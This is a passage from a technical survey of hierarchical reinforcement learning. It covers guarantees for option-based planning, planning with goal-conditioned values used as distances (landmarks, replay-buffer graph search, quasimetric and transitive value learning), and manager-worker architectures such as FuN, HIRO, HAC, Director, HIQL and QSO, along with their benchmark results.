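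Their approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the task itself, so they are useful mainly for judging faster heuristics. David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), presents the same results and warns that they cover only value iteration, and so only part of what speeding up planning means. The analysis also leaves out the work of building the option models.

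### A guarantee for plans over regions

Researchers have recently tried to recover the value guarantee for planners that merge states. Cipollone and colleagues start with a high-level model whose states each represent a whole region of the environment. They call the model realizable if, for every high-level action, the agent has an option that does at least nearly as well as the model predicts, wherever the agent enters the region. The model's predictions may also depend on the region the agent came from, which often indicates the entrance it used.

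Suppose the options fall short of the model by at most $\rho$ in reward and by at most $\delta$ in the discounted weight of any neighbouring region. In those terms, the paper's main theorem limits the gap between the planned value and the achieved value to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma} + \frac{n\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\bar\gamma)}$$

where $n$ is the number of regions and $\bar\gamma$ is the high-level discount factor. The number of states in the original environment does not appear and may be infinite. The agent can also learn the option for each region separately.

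However, the bound guarantees a small gap only if the weights are very accurate. With ten regions, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\bar\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 100. Each weight must then be accurate to within 0.0001 to guarantee a gap of at most 1. In the example with two entrances, a high-level model that did not distinguish between them would have far larger errors.

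Cipollone and colleagues also prove when the high-level planner can have a shorter horizon, meaning a discount factor $\bar\gamma$ below $\gamma$. Regions must take several steps to cross, and rewards inside them must be rare. If any option can leave a region in one step, the two discount factors must be equal. Similarly, including a single primitive action among the options removes the guaranteed speed-up from value iteration.

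The RARL algorithm learns the options and lowers the high-level rewards when they prove too optimistic. Under several assumptions, it needs only polynomially many samples to find a near-optimal policy. A designer has to supply the division into regions and nearly correct high-level transitions, and the algorithm cannot revise the division. The paper supports RARL with proofs and reports no experiments.

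### OaK: an agent built around options

In a 2025 talk, Richard Sutton proposed OaK (options and knowledge), an architecture for an agent that creates its own options and plans with models of them throughout its life. The agent constructs features that describe its experience. For each promising feature, it sets itself the subtask of reaching states where that feature is present. It learns an option for each subtask and a model of each option, then plans with the models. The results of planning help it decide which features to keep, and new features can build on earlier ones.

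The 2022 experiments with reward-respecting subtasks demonstrated the middle steps of this process, from subtask to planning, but only in small gridworlds with hand-chosen features.

OaK would also have to construct useful features, discard poor ones and keep learning for as long as it runs. Sutton acknowledged that this requires neural networks that learn continually and reliably, which existing methods did not provide. The agent needs only a useful set of options, not the smallest one, so the hardness results do not rule OaK out. But no one has proved that its way of selecting features would find such a set, and each option it keeps adds another model to learn and another option to compare during planning.

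## Planning with goal-conditioned values as distances

Unlike an option model, a goal-conditioned value function gives only one number for each pair of state and goal. But if actions have predictable results, a planner can use this number to work out how many steps it takes to reach the goal from that state, and it can find routes using only these distances.

### From a value to a number of steps

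Suppose the only reward is for reaching the goal, and the value is 1 at the goal itself. If the shortest route from $s$ to $g$ takes $d(s,g)$ steps, then

$$V^*(s,g) = \gamma^{\,d(s,g)} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad d(s,g) = \frac{\ln V^*(s,g)}{\ln \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a value of 0.349 means ten steps. (Under the UVFA convention, the logarithm gives one step too few.)

Learned values have errors, and the logarithm magnifies them when the values are small. The table shows the effect of an error of +0.01 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

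| True distance | True value | Learned value | Distance according to the learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3487 | 0.3587 | 9.7 |
| 30 | 0.0424 | 0.0524 | 28.0 |
| 60 | 0.0018 | 0.0118 | 42.1 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0100 | 43.7 |

The error hardly matters at ten steps, but it makes goals at 60 and 100 steps look almost equally far away. With an error of −0.01, the last two values would be negative and not correspond to any distance.

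A higher discount factor extends the useful range but makes short distances less accurate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same error of +0.01 turns 10 steps into 8.9, 60 into 58.2 and 600 into 437.

A planner can avoid the problem by adding up only short distances. If a 60-step route is split into six ten-step stretches, and each is estimated at 9.7 steps, the total is 58.2. The error is then less than two steps instead of 18.

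### Kaelbling's landmarks

Kaelbling's landmark method of 1993 already worked this way. Her agent learned expected numbers of steps directly, so it needed no logarithm, and it learned them only within each region and to neighbouring landmarks. At every time step, it chose an action as follows:

1. Find the landmark nearest to the agent and the landmark nearest to the goal.
2. If they are the same, take the action with the shortest learned distance to the goal.
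3. Otherwise, find the shortest path between the two landmarks, and take the action with the shortest learned distance to the second landmark on that path.

Kaelbling found these paths with a version of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which combines the distances between neighbouring points into shortest distances between all pairs. The agent repeated this calculation every 1,000 steps as its estimates improved.

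The agent aims at landmarks but rarely reaches them, because it switches to the next landmark as soon as it enters a new region. This switching suited Kaelbling's test grid, where an action led to the intended cell only 20% of the time and otherwise to one of the cells around it. She objected that a feudal manager hands over control until its command ends, by which time a random slip may have made the command inappropriate. In *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, Kaelbling (1996) compares her method to navigating in a harbour, where a steering error does no harm if the navigator keeps choosing a new point to aim at.

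The landmarks cause some detours. From the cell directly above one goal, the agent aimed at a landmark in the next region instead of stepping down to the goal. But the program ran more than three times as fast as the one with the full table of distances. With a well-chosen number of landmarks, its memory use grows with the number of states to the power of 4/3 instead of 2. Random arrangements of landmarks gave similar results in this grid, but someone still had to divide the grid into regions beforehand.

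### Search on the replay buffer

Dividing the environment into regions by hand is impractical when states are camera images. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) instead uses the agent's own past observations as landmarks. It takes them from the replay buffer, the store of experience from which an off-policy agent learns.

The agent first learns a goal-conditioned policy and its values, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. The value is then simply the negative of the distance. An unreachable goal would have a value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output, so the network instead gives a probability for each possible number of steps. Its last category covers all distances above a limit. After training, the agent plans in five steps:

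1. Treat each stored observation as a node in a graph.
2. Use the value function to estimate the distance from every node to every other node. Draw an edge wherever the estimate is below a chosen maximum, and ignore longer estimates.
3. Add the current state and the goal to the graph by the same rule.
4. Find the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for graphs.
5. Give the policy the first waypoint on the path as its goal, take one action, and plan again from the new state.

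If the final goal is within the maximum distance and no farther away than the first waypoint, the agent heads straight for it. The agent also uses the ordinary policy to pursue the final goal directly if the graph contains no path.

With 1,000 stored observations, the second step takes about a million distance estimates. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore computed the shortest paths between all stored observations in advance and updated them only occasionally. The number of new estimates per decision then grows only linearly with the number of observations.

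In two simple mazes, the policy alone reached nearby goals but failed on distant ones. With search, the same policy reached goals more than 100 steps away with little drop in success. In a simulated house, where the agent had only images, search kept the success rate at around 90% for goals up to 20 steps away, while the other methods' success rates fell quickly with distance.

Eysenbach and colleagues also trained an agent in 100 houses and tested it in 22 new ones. In each new house, the agent built its graph from 1,000 random observations, without further training. With search, it reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without search, these rates were below 20% and close to zero. The learned distances therefore transferred to new houses, but only over short ranges.

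These were strong results in 2019, but the distances are small compared with later benchmarks, where some tasks take thousands of steps. The agent in *Search on the Replay Buffer* also learned by acting in the environment. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies graph search to agents that learn from fixed recordings. It converts the values from several existing methods into distances, using a separate formula for each because their reward conventions differ.

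### The damage from one false edge

Suppose the true route to a goal leads around a wall through six edges of ten steps each. The first and fifth waypoints lie on opposite sides of the wall, 40 steps apart, but their images look alike and the network estimates a distance of three steps. The shortest path in the graph appears to take 10 + 3 + 10 = 23 steps instead of 60. The agent walks to the wall and tries to go through it. Planning again does not help, because the false edge is still in the graph.

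Eysenbach and colleagues call such an edge a "wormhole". Even rare errors matter, because 1,000 observations form 999,000 ordered pairs. If the network badly underestimates the distance for one pair in 100,000, the graph contains about ten false edges, and a search for the shortest path will favour them. An overestimated distance usually does less harm, since the planner can often find another route.

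To fix this, they trained several networks independently and used either the average or the largest of the networks' estimates, which worked about equally well. This raised success by 10% to 20% for goals at least ten steps away. The method also depended on predicting a probability for each distance. Without that, the agent did worse than one that moved at random.

A comparison with an earlier graph-search method, semi-parametric topological memory, confirms that accurate distances matter. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave their own planner the earlier method's policy for reaching waypoints, performance stayed the same. The main remaining difference was that the earlier method had learned its distances from random behaviour, which made them less reliable for predicting which waypoints the policy could reach.

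### One-way distances

Graph search corrects inconsistent distances after the network has learned them. The network could instead have a structure that rules out some inconsistencies from the start. Shortest distances always satisfy the triangle inequality,

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

because going from $s$ to $g$ by way of $w$ is one of the available routes. If $w$ is ten steps from $s$ and $g$ is 12 steps from $w$, then $g$ cannot be more than 22 steps from $s$. An ordinary network may still estimate 35.

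The distance between two states often depends on the direction of travel. A car may roll down a hill in 20 steps but need 80 to climb it. A quasimetric is a distance function that allows this asymmetry. It is never negative, is zero from any state to itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, proved that if each step has a penalty, the lowest total penalties between states always form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric describes the lowest total penalties in some MDP. With a single fixed goal, however, the optimal values can form any pattern.

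The result holds only for optimal behaviour. A policy might go straight from A to B and straight from B to C, but wander when its task is to go from A to C. Its distances would then violate the triangle inequality.

To build the inequality into a network, one part turns each state into a list of numbers, and a fixed kind of formula turns two lists into a distance. A simple example for lists $x$ and $y$ is

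$$d(x,y) = \sum_i \max(0,\; y_i - x_i)$$

This formula satisfies the triangle inequality for any three lists, and $d(x,y)$ can differ from $d(y,x)$. Wang and colleagues use a more flexible formula with the same properties.

Their training method, quasimetric RL, pushes randomly chosen states as far apart as possible without letting any recorded step appear longer than its actual cost. It does not bootstrap. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The links can't stretch, so the shortest chain sets the final distance. In the corridor, neighbouring cells may be at most one step apart, so by the triangle inequality the estimated distance from cell 0 to cell 100 can't exceed 100 steps. Training pushes the estimate up to that limit.

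Wang and colleagues tested quasimetric RL on a car that must build up speed to climb a hill. The training data came from random driving, and the test included nine target states. On a scale where 100 is perfect, quasimetric RL scored 86 and ordinary Q-learning with relabelled goals scored 22. A version that made distances the same in both directions scored 73. Q-learning with a quasimetric network also scored 86, so in this task the structure of the network mattered more than the new training method.

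On a simulated robot arm, however, a standard method with a quasimetric network was among the worst. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate policies during training, whose values need not form a quasimetric. Quasimetric RL learned to push an object with about a fifth of the data that contrastive RL needed.

Consistent distances can still be wrong, however. In the 2026 comparison on the five hardest OGBench tasks, quasimetric RL averaged only 1%.

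### Learning long values by joining short ones

For values, the triangle inequality becomes a product:

$$V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g)$$

The two sides are equal if $w$ lies on a shortest route. This suggests an update that learns long distances by combining shorter ones:

$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

The starting values are 1 for a state to itself, $\gamma$ for states one step apart, and 0 for all other pairs. The first round finds all routes of two steps, the second all those of up to four, and the third all those of up to eight. Researchers call this divide and conquer.

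The update converges to the correct distances when the values are stored in a table, but with a neural network the maximum tends to select midpoints with overestimated values, which has the same effect as a false edge in a graph. Until recently, methods that learned this way without a separate planner had worked only in toy environments.

In *Transitive RL*, Park and colleagues restricted midpoints to states between the start and the goal on the same recorded trajectory. Performance fell substantially when they allowed random states as midpoints. They also replaced the strict maximum with a loss that penalises underestimates somewhat more than overestimates.

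DCRL, the method in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, removes the maximum over midpoints when it joins the pieces of a trajectory, because it always splits a piece in the middle. If each half took 50 steps, the whole took 100. This is the length of the recorded route, including any detours, so DCRL uses a second update to find shorter routes. The update follows a recording for $n$ steps, then uses the estimated value from there to a goal that may come from a different recording.

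Both updates improve DCRL's success rate. On ten standard OGBench environments, DCRL succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 39% without the recursive joining and 45% without the second update. Replacing the fixed halves with a maximum over midpoints lowered the rate to 62%.

The table compares these methods on the five hardest tasks. Multi-step TD bootstraps after several steps instead of one. TDP is an earlier method that also joins values.

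| Task | Multi-step TD | TDP | Transitive RL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 78 | 2 | 79 | 93 |
| 4 × 5 button puzzle | 92 | 0 | 97 | 100 |
| 4 × 6 button puzzle | 53 | 0 | 51 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 21 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 49 | 0 | 45 | 64 |

Transitive RL improved greatly on TDP, but multi-step TD did about as well as Transitive RL on the first three tasks and better on the four cubes. The main advantage of Transitive RL is that it doesn't require choosing the number of steps for each task. DCRL is clearly more accurate over long distances, but its second update requires that choice. On two long tasks, DCRL beat the alternatives when $n$ was at least 25. When $n$ was 1 or 5, it did about as well as TD and worse than a version of Transitive RL with the same second update.

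### When outcomes are random

All of these joining methods assume predictable actions. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, show what happens otherwise. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A but ten steps from B, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The correct value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^{11} \approx 0.938$$

which corresponds to about 6.4 steps. The joining update instead gives $\gamma^2 \approx 0.980$, or two steps, because it treats the recorded step to A as one the agent can take whenever it likes.

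Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the update converges to the length of the luckiest possible route, and that more data does not correct this error. The error comes from the starting values, which assign $\gamma$ to every recorded step regardless of how likely its outcome was. The product inequality still holds for correct values in random environments.

They also identify a limitation of Transitive RL that applies even in deterministic environments. The start, midpoint and goal must lie on one trajectory, so a pair of states that never appear in the same trajectory gets no update.

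GTRL addresses both problems with one-step TD updates, which average over possible outcomes and work for any goal in the data. When the goal appears later in the same trajectory, GTRL uses the larger of the one-step target and the joined target. It also gives less weight to examples in which the agent was lucky.

| Tasks | Transitive RL | Best other earlier method | GTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes with random teleporters | 32.5 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
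| Five tasks with short recordings | 9.8 | 24.8 | 35.2 |
| Ten standard tasks | 55.2 | 53.5 | 72.7 |

The gain is smallest in the teleporter mazes, where implicit V-learning, which does not join values, was about four points behind. Much of the improvement comes from training on goals outside the current trajectory. Removing those goals cut success by up to 61 points on predictable tasks and up to 20 on random ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of states with no shared trajectory still depend on slow one-step updates.

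Even a correct value can be low either because the route is long or because the agent is unlikely to reach the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end has a value of 0.495, the same as a safe route of about 70 steps. Random slips like those in Kaelbling's grid are less of a problem, because the agent can recover and choose a new aim.

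### What the planner needs

Planning with distances requires a set of states that can serve as goals and are close enough together to form a route. It also requires values that are reliable over short distances and a policy that can reach nearby goals.

Planning with these distances does not require a model that predicts future states. Kaelbling's method learns without one, and Eysenbach and colleagues argue that predicting a single distance is much easier than predicting an image with thousands of numbers. Their planner uses only states the agent has observed as waypoints, which rules out impossible waypoints but also prevents it from planning through places the agent has never seen.

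Accurate distances do not guarantee good actions, because goals in opposite directions can be equally far away. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), Hyeon, Park and colleagues tested whether a goal representation learned from values loses information that a policy needs. On OGBench's cube tasks, they gave two low-level policies subgoals taken from optimal routes. The policy that used a representation learned from values succeeded far less often than the one trained together with its representation. The values mostly rose along the route as they should, so poor distance estimates were not the main cause. A planner may therefore find the right waypoints and still fail because the policy cannot follow them.

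### Rewards along the route

A planner that counts steps ignores penalties along the way, and it cannot handle tasks with no end state to reach, such as keeping a pole upright.

Costs are easier to include than rewards. Wang and colleagues let each step have its own cost, so the distance can measure total cost and the shortest route can avoid penalties. But if the penalties change, the agent must relearn its distances.

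Positive rewards are a deeper problem. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and a loop of four steps passes a coin worth 5. The loop's total reward is 1, so its length would be −1, which no quasimetric can represent. If the coin reappears, every lap reduces the total length, so no shortest route exists. Park and colleagues leave open whether joining values can work for tasks with general rewards.

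A planner could keep measuring distance in steps and separately learn to predict the reward the agent collects along each edge. This prediction is the reward part of an option model and, like the rest of the model, depends on the policy the agent follows between the two waypoints.

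## Managers and workers in deep reinforcement learning

A graph planner runs a search each time it needs a waypoint. A manager network instead learns from experience which subgoals lead to high reward, and then picks one in a single forward pass. This is the feudal design of 1992 implemented with neural networks. The manager can choose from a continuous range of goals instead of five commands, and the worker is a goal-conditioned policy that can generalise between goals.

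### FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the design to video games. Their agent, FuN, has one manager and one worker, which share the layers that process the screen image. The manager uses the output of those layers to compute its own description of the state, a list of numbers $s_t$. It then sets a goal $g_t$, which is a direction in the space of such lists. The worker's task is to change the state in that direction over the next $c$ steps (10 in the experiments), rather than to reach a particular state.

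The worker's goal reward measures how well the agent's recent movement matches recent goals:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the state has changed in exactly the requested direction, 0 if it has changed at right angles to that direction, and $-1$ if it has changed in the opposite direction. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can make a small shift in the state more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many states. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, for example, one goal made the worker swim up for air.

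The manager learns from the environment's reward alone. Its update is

$$\nabla g_t = A_t \, \nabla_\theta \cos\big(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the manager's parameters and $A_t$ is the return minus the manager's estimate of it. If the return was better than expected, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the agent actually moved. If it was worse, the goal turns away. The update treats the manager as if it chose the movement itself, which is accurate only if the worker tends to follow its goals. In the 1992 system, a manager's values changed only when the levels below had obeyed. FuN has no such check, but the goal reward should make the worker more obedient as training goes on.

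The manager outputs a goal at every step, but its learning and memory work on a longer timescale. It learns from changes in state over ten steps, and its memory consists of ten groups of units updated in turn, so each group changes only once every ten steps. The worker receives the sum of the last few goals, so its instructions change gradually.

FuN also relaxes reward hiding. The worker maximises the environment's return plus $\alpha$ times the return from the goal reward, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A worker trained on the goal reward alone did worse, but still did better than several other variants, including one with absolute goals.

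FuN's best-known result, from 2017, was on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with lethal traps and few rewards. FuN solved the first room in under 200 million steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A flat agent with an ordinary recurrent memory needed more than 300 million steps to solve that room and then made no progress until about 900 million. On *Frostbite*, FuN scored about seven times as much as the other agents. But the flat agent did better on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*, where planning far ahead may matter less. The learning curves show only the five best of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so they are weak evidence of how reliable either agent was.

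### When the same subgoal leads somewhere else

FuN learned from fresh experience and then discarded it. Off-policy learning would need far less data by reusing old records, but these can mislead a manager as its worker improves. Suppose the manager in cell 40 of the corridor sets cell 50 as the subgoal, and a poorly trained worker reaches only cell 43 in ten steps. The stored record links "aim for 50" to an arrival at 43, but a better worker would now reach 50. This moving-target problem would stop producing new errors once the worker converged, but the old records would remain in the replay buffer.

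Two methods, developed independently at about the same time, change the record:

| Method | Subgoal in the record | Arrival | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50 | 43 | The worker still behaves as it did then |
| HIRO | Whichever subgoal would make today's worker repeat the recorded actions | 43 | One of the candidate subgoals explains those actions well |
| Hierarchical actor-critic | 43 | 43 | The worker reaches any subgoal within its range |

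HIRO comes from Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Its manager asks for a change in the raw state, such as a new position and posture for a four-legged robot, and the worker's reward is minus the distance between the requested state and the one it reaches. Between the manager's choices, the remaining change is recalculated after every step, so the target stays in the same place. Before using an old record, HIRO compares ten candidate subgoals. They are the original one, the change that actually occurred, and eight random ones close to that change. It keeps the candidate $\tilde g$ with the smallest

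$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \big\| a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \big\|^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the recorded action and $\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ is what the current worker would do. The record's states and rewards stay the same.

After up to ten million steps of training, HIRO reached the end of a U-shaped maze in 99% of attempts. It succeeded 92% of the time when the robot had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. A flat agent made almost no progress. Because FuN's code was not public, Nachum and colleagues added its main features to their own agent. This version scored zero on all three tasks. They attribute much of the difference to HIRO's use of raw states as goals, because these give the worker a useful reward from the first step, while goals in a learned space mean little early in training.

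The correction clearly helped HIRO only on the two block tasks, and HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks without it. On a simpler task of collecting apples, training the worker first and then freezing it worked better than correcting old records. On the harder tasks, freezing the worker made results worse, because it had to keep learning as the robot reached new parts of the environment.

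*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017; final version 2019) introduced hierarchical actor-critic (HAC). HAC records the state the worker reached as if it were the subgoal the manager had set. The manager's reward is $-1$ for each subgoal until the agent reaches the final goal, whatever path the worker took. Neither the recorded outcome nor the reward then depends on the worker's skill, so each level can learn as though the one below were already perfect. HAC also uses ordinary hindsight relabelling of the goal at every level.

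If the worker has ten steps, this relabelling produces only subgoals that the worker reached within ten steps. The manager therefore gets no experience of setting a subgoal 60 steps away, and its network may give that subgoal a high value by mistake. To correct this, HAC tests some subgoals by having the levels below act without random exploration and giving the manager a penalty of $-10$ if they miss. Too many tests would bring back the moving-target problem, because the outcomes depend on the current worker.

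In all of Levy and colleagues' tasks, which ranged from grids to simulated robots, agents with three levels outperformed those with two, which outperformed those with one. The two-level version also outperformed HIRO on three robot tasks. But HIRO had no hindsight relabelling for its goals, so the comparison does not isolate the effects of the two remedies. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared both kinds of relabelling within one system on a U-shaped maze. Both sped up learning and HIRO's did better there, but neither remedy is clearly superior across tasks.

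### Goals inside a learned world model

Another way to avoid the problem is to generate new experience with the current worker whenever the manager needs it. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) does this with an agent called Director. Director first learns a world model, which compresses camera images into lists of 1,024 numbers and predicts how these lists change. The manager and worker then use their current policies to practise on trajectories predicted by this model, so old records need no correction.

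Choosing 1,024 numbers directly would be hard for the manager, so a second network compresses each list of numbers into eight symbols with eight possible values each, which gives about 17 million codes. Every eight steps, the manager picks a code, and the network expands it into a full goal for the worker. The manager often picks goals that are much more than eight steps away. It maximises the environment's reward plus a small bonus for reaching states that the compression network reconstructs badly, which are usually unfamiliar ones.

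Director rewards the worker only for resembling the goal, which restores the reward hiding that FuN had relaxed. Hafner and colleagues objected that a worker that receives the task reward might be solving the task without much help from its manager. But their results partly support FuN's choice. On standard benchmarks, giving the worker some task reward closed the remaining performance gap to DreamerV2, a flat agent with the same kind of world model.

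The hierarchy helped when rewards were rare. In four mazes, a four-legged robot had only a camera and its joint sensors, and it earned a reward only while touching the target. Director learned all four mazes, while DreamerV2 learned only the smallest. A flat agent with an exploration bonus failed to master even that one because its erratic movements kept flipping the robot over. Another test required stepping on coloured pads in the right order. Director learned every version, while the flat agent with the bonus could manage three pads but earned no reward with six.

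Because the world model can turn goals back into images, a person can see the goals the manager sets. In a survival game, for instance, the images showed more wood in the inventory and, at nightfall, a cave to hide in. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces trained managers and workers with planning at several time scales within a world model, which raised a real robot arm's success rate at moving objects from 0% to 70%.

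### Two policies from one value function

HIRO, HAC and Director all learn separate values for the two levels. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, showed that one goal-conditioned value function is enough when the agent learns from fixed recordings. Given a recorded state $s_t$ and a final goal $g$, the two policies learn by imitating the recordings, with more weight on examples that have a large advantage:

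$$A^{\text{manager}} = V(s_{t+k},g) - V(s_t,g), \qquad A^{\text{worker}} = V(s_{t+1},s_{t+k}) - V(s_t,s_{t+k})$$

The manager learns to propose states $k$ steps ahead that bring the agent closer to $g$. The worker learns which single action brings the agent closer to the proposed state. Only the worker needs action labels, so the value function and the manager can learn from video. As in HAC, every subgoal in the training data is a state that the recorded behaviour reached.

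It may seem odd that splitting the policy helps when both halves use the same imperfect values. Park and colleagues explain it with an agent on a line that can step left or right, with the goal $T$ steps to the right. The true value of a state is minus its distance from the goal. Suppose each learned value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times that distance. To choose a step, a flat policy compares values that truly differ by 2, and it goes the wrong way with probability

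$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $T$ grows, this approaches a coin toss. The manager compares states $k$ steps to either side, whose values differ by $2k$, and the worker looks only $k$ steps ahead, where the errors are small. The probability that the hierarchy goes wrong is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{(T/k)^2+1}}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{k^2+1}}\right)$$

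For a goal 100 steps away and $\sigma = 0.1$, the flat policy errs 44% of the time. The limit for the hierarchy depends on $k$:

| Steps to the subgoal, $k$ | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible error rate | 44% | 24% | 16% | 24% | 44% |

With $k=1$, the manager faces the flat policy's problem, and with $k=100$ the worker does. The best distance is in between.

The example probably overstates the benefit. A neural network tends to make similar errors in neighbouring states, and these shared errors cancel out when the states' values are compared. HIQL's value function, which learns without action labels, also tends to overestimate values in random environments.

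### Shorter horizons for both levels

HIQL's subgoals shorten the policies' tasks, but its value function still learns from one-step updates, so bootstrapping errors can build up over the whole distance to the goal. Park, Frans and colleagues, who measured those errors in the combination lock, argued in 2025 that both the values and the policy need a shorter horizon. In their two-level method, SHARSA, the manager learns its own values from jumps of $k$ steps, and the worker only has to reach a state $k$ steps away.

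In the 2026 comparison on five very long tasks, SHARSA's average was only six points higher than that of multi-step TD, which updates value estimates across several steps at a time but uses no subgoals. The methods also differ in other ways, so this gap is only a rough estimate of how much subgoals help.

### What should a subgoal contain?

SHARSA's subgoals are complete states. For a robot, this includes every joint angle, most of which the manager has no reason to care about. HIQL's manager outputs a shorter code, which the value function learns along with the values. Such a code can merge two goals that are equally far away in opposite directions, as Hyeon and colleagues found on the cube tasks. They made the requirement precise. Let $Z$ be the code for goal $G$ in state $S$, and let $A$ be the best action. The code is action-sufficient if

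$$I(A;G \mid S,Z) = 0$$

This means that, given the state and the code, the full goal adds no information about what the worker should do. A code can fail to meet this condition even if it preserves every value exactly.

Hyeon and colleagues checked this in a 4 by 4 grid with two movable cubes, which is small enough to calculate everything exactly. A code that gave only the direction of the goal along each axis worked well, even though it lost the distance and therefore the value, while a code that gave only the exact value worked badly. Across many codes, performance was much more closely related to how much information about actions a code lost than to how much information about values it lost.

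To fix this, they train the code together with the worker. They prove that if the worker's imitation loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible, the code has lost at most $\epsilon$ of the information about the best action. In an improved version of HIQL, switching to this kind of code raised success from 26% to 42% with two cubes, from 16% to 41% with three and from 1% to 28% with four. With camera images, it raised success on a cube task from 5% to 53%. When the worker received the complete subgoal, which loses no information, success was only 27% with two cubes and 23% with three, because the manager had to predict many irrelevant details.

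A code that suits the worker may contain distinctions that the manager doesn't need. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues, 2026) trains the code on the value functions of both levels. The encoder takes the current state and the state $k$ steps later. The worker's value function uses the code as a goal, which separates subgoals that need different actions. The manager's value function uses it as an action, which encourages the encoder to merge outcomes that are equally useful. Moving two metres down can then have the same code anywhere in a maze. These codes are options only in a loose sense, because each lasts a fixed number of steps during training and has no stopping rule of its own.

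Removing the influence of either value function lowered success, but on different tasks. Using only the worker's value function reduced success in a giant maze from 68% to 38%, and using only the manager's reduced success with two cubes from 70% to 47%.

Wibault and colleagues compared their method, QSO, with earlier methods on 11 OGBench tasks. The table shows results for seven of the tasks and the average over all 11. The action-sequence method is a flat policy that outputs several actions at once, and DSHARSA is a variant of SHARSA.

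| Task | Implicit Q-learning (flat) | Action sequences (flat) | HIQL | SHARSA | DSHARSA | QSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 54 | 68 | 72 | 68 |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 1 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Two cubes | 20 | 72 | 7 | 72 | 80 | 70 |
| Three cubes | 6 | 23 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 22 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle | 100 | 81 | 48 | 78 | 85 | 72 |
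| 4 × 4 button puzzle | 71 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 72 | 92 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 29 | 32 | 20 | 46 | 49 | 54 |

QSO's lead over DSHARSA comes from the humanoid maze. Without that task, both average about 50%. A version of QSO that used complete states as subgoals scored 44% in the humanoid maze, so the learned code seems to explain much of the gain there. But in a maze with teleporters, the learned code lowered success from 66% to 54%. Wibault and colleagues acknowledge that the manager's values are too optimistic in random environments, because each code gets credit for the outcome that happened to follow it. They add that HIQL and SHARSA have the same weakness.

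The two levels also came to rely on different information. In the giant maze, slow-changing quantities such as position accounted for 88% of the variation in the manager's state values, while fast-changing ones accounted for 59% of the variation in the worker's policy. Dayan and Hinton had imposed a similar division by hand when they hid information from each level.

### Is the hierarchy what helps?

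Primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP, so the benefit of a hierarchy must lie in how the agent learns. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to identify this benefit using HIRO and four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot.

They first varied the manager's time scale separately for learning and for acting. For learning, transitions mainly needed to cover more than one step, and lengthening them beyond that brought no clear gain. Holding a subgoal for longer while acting helped on three of the four tasks.

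They then trained a flat agent on a mixture of 70% its own experience and 30% a hierarchical agent's. If the manager's subgoals made learning easier, the flat agent should have fallen behind the hierarchical one. With rewards summed over three steps, it did about as well on three tasks and slightly worse in the maze. The same flat agent made no progress when trained only on its own experience. It had lacked good data, which suggests that the hierarchy helped by improving exploration.

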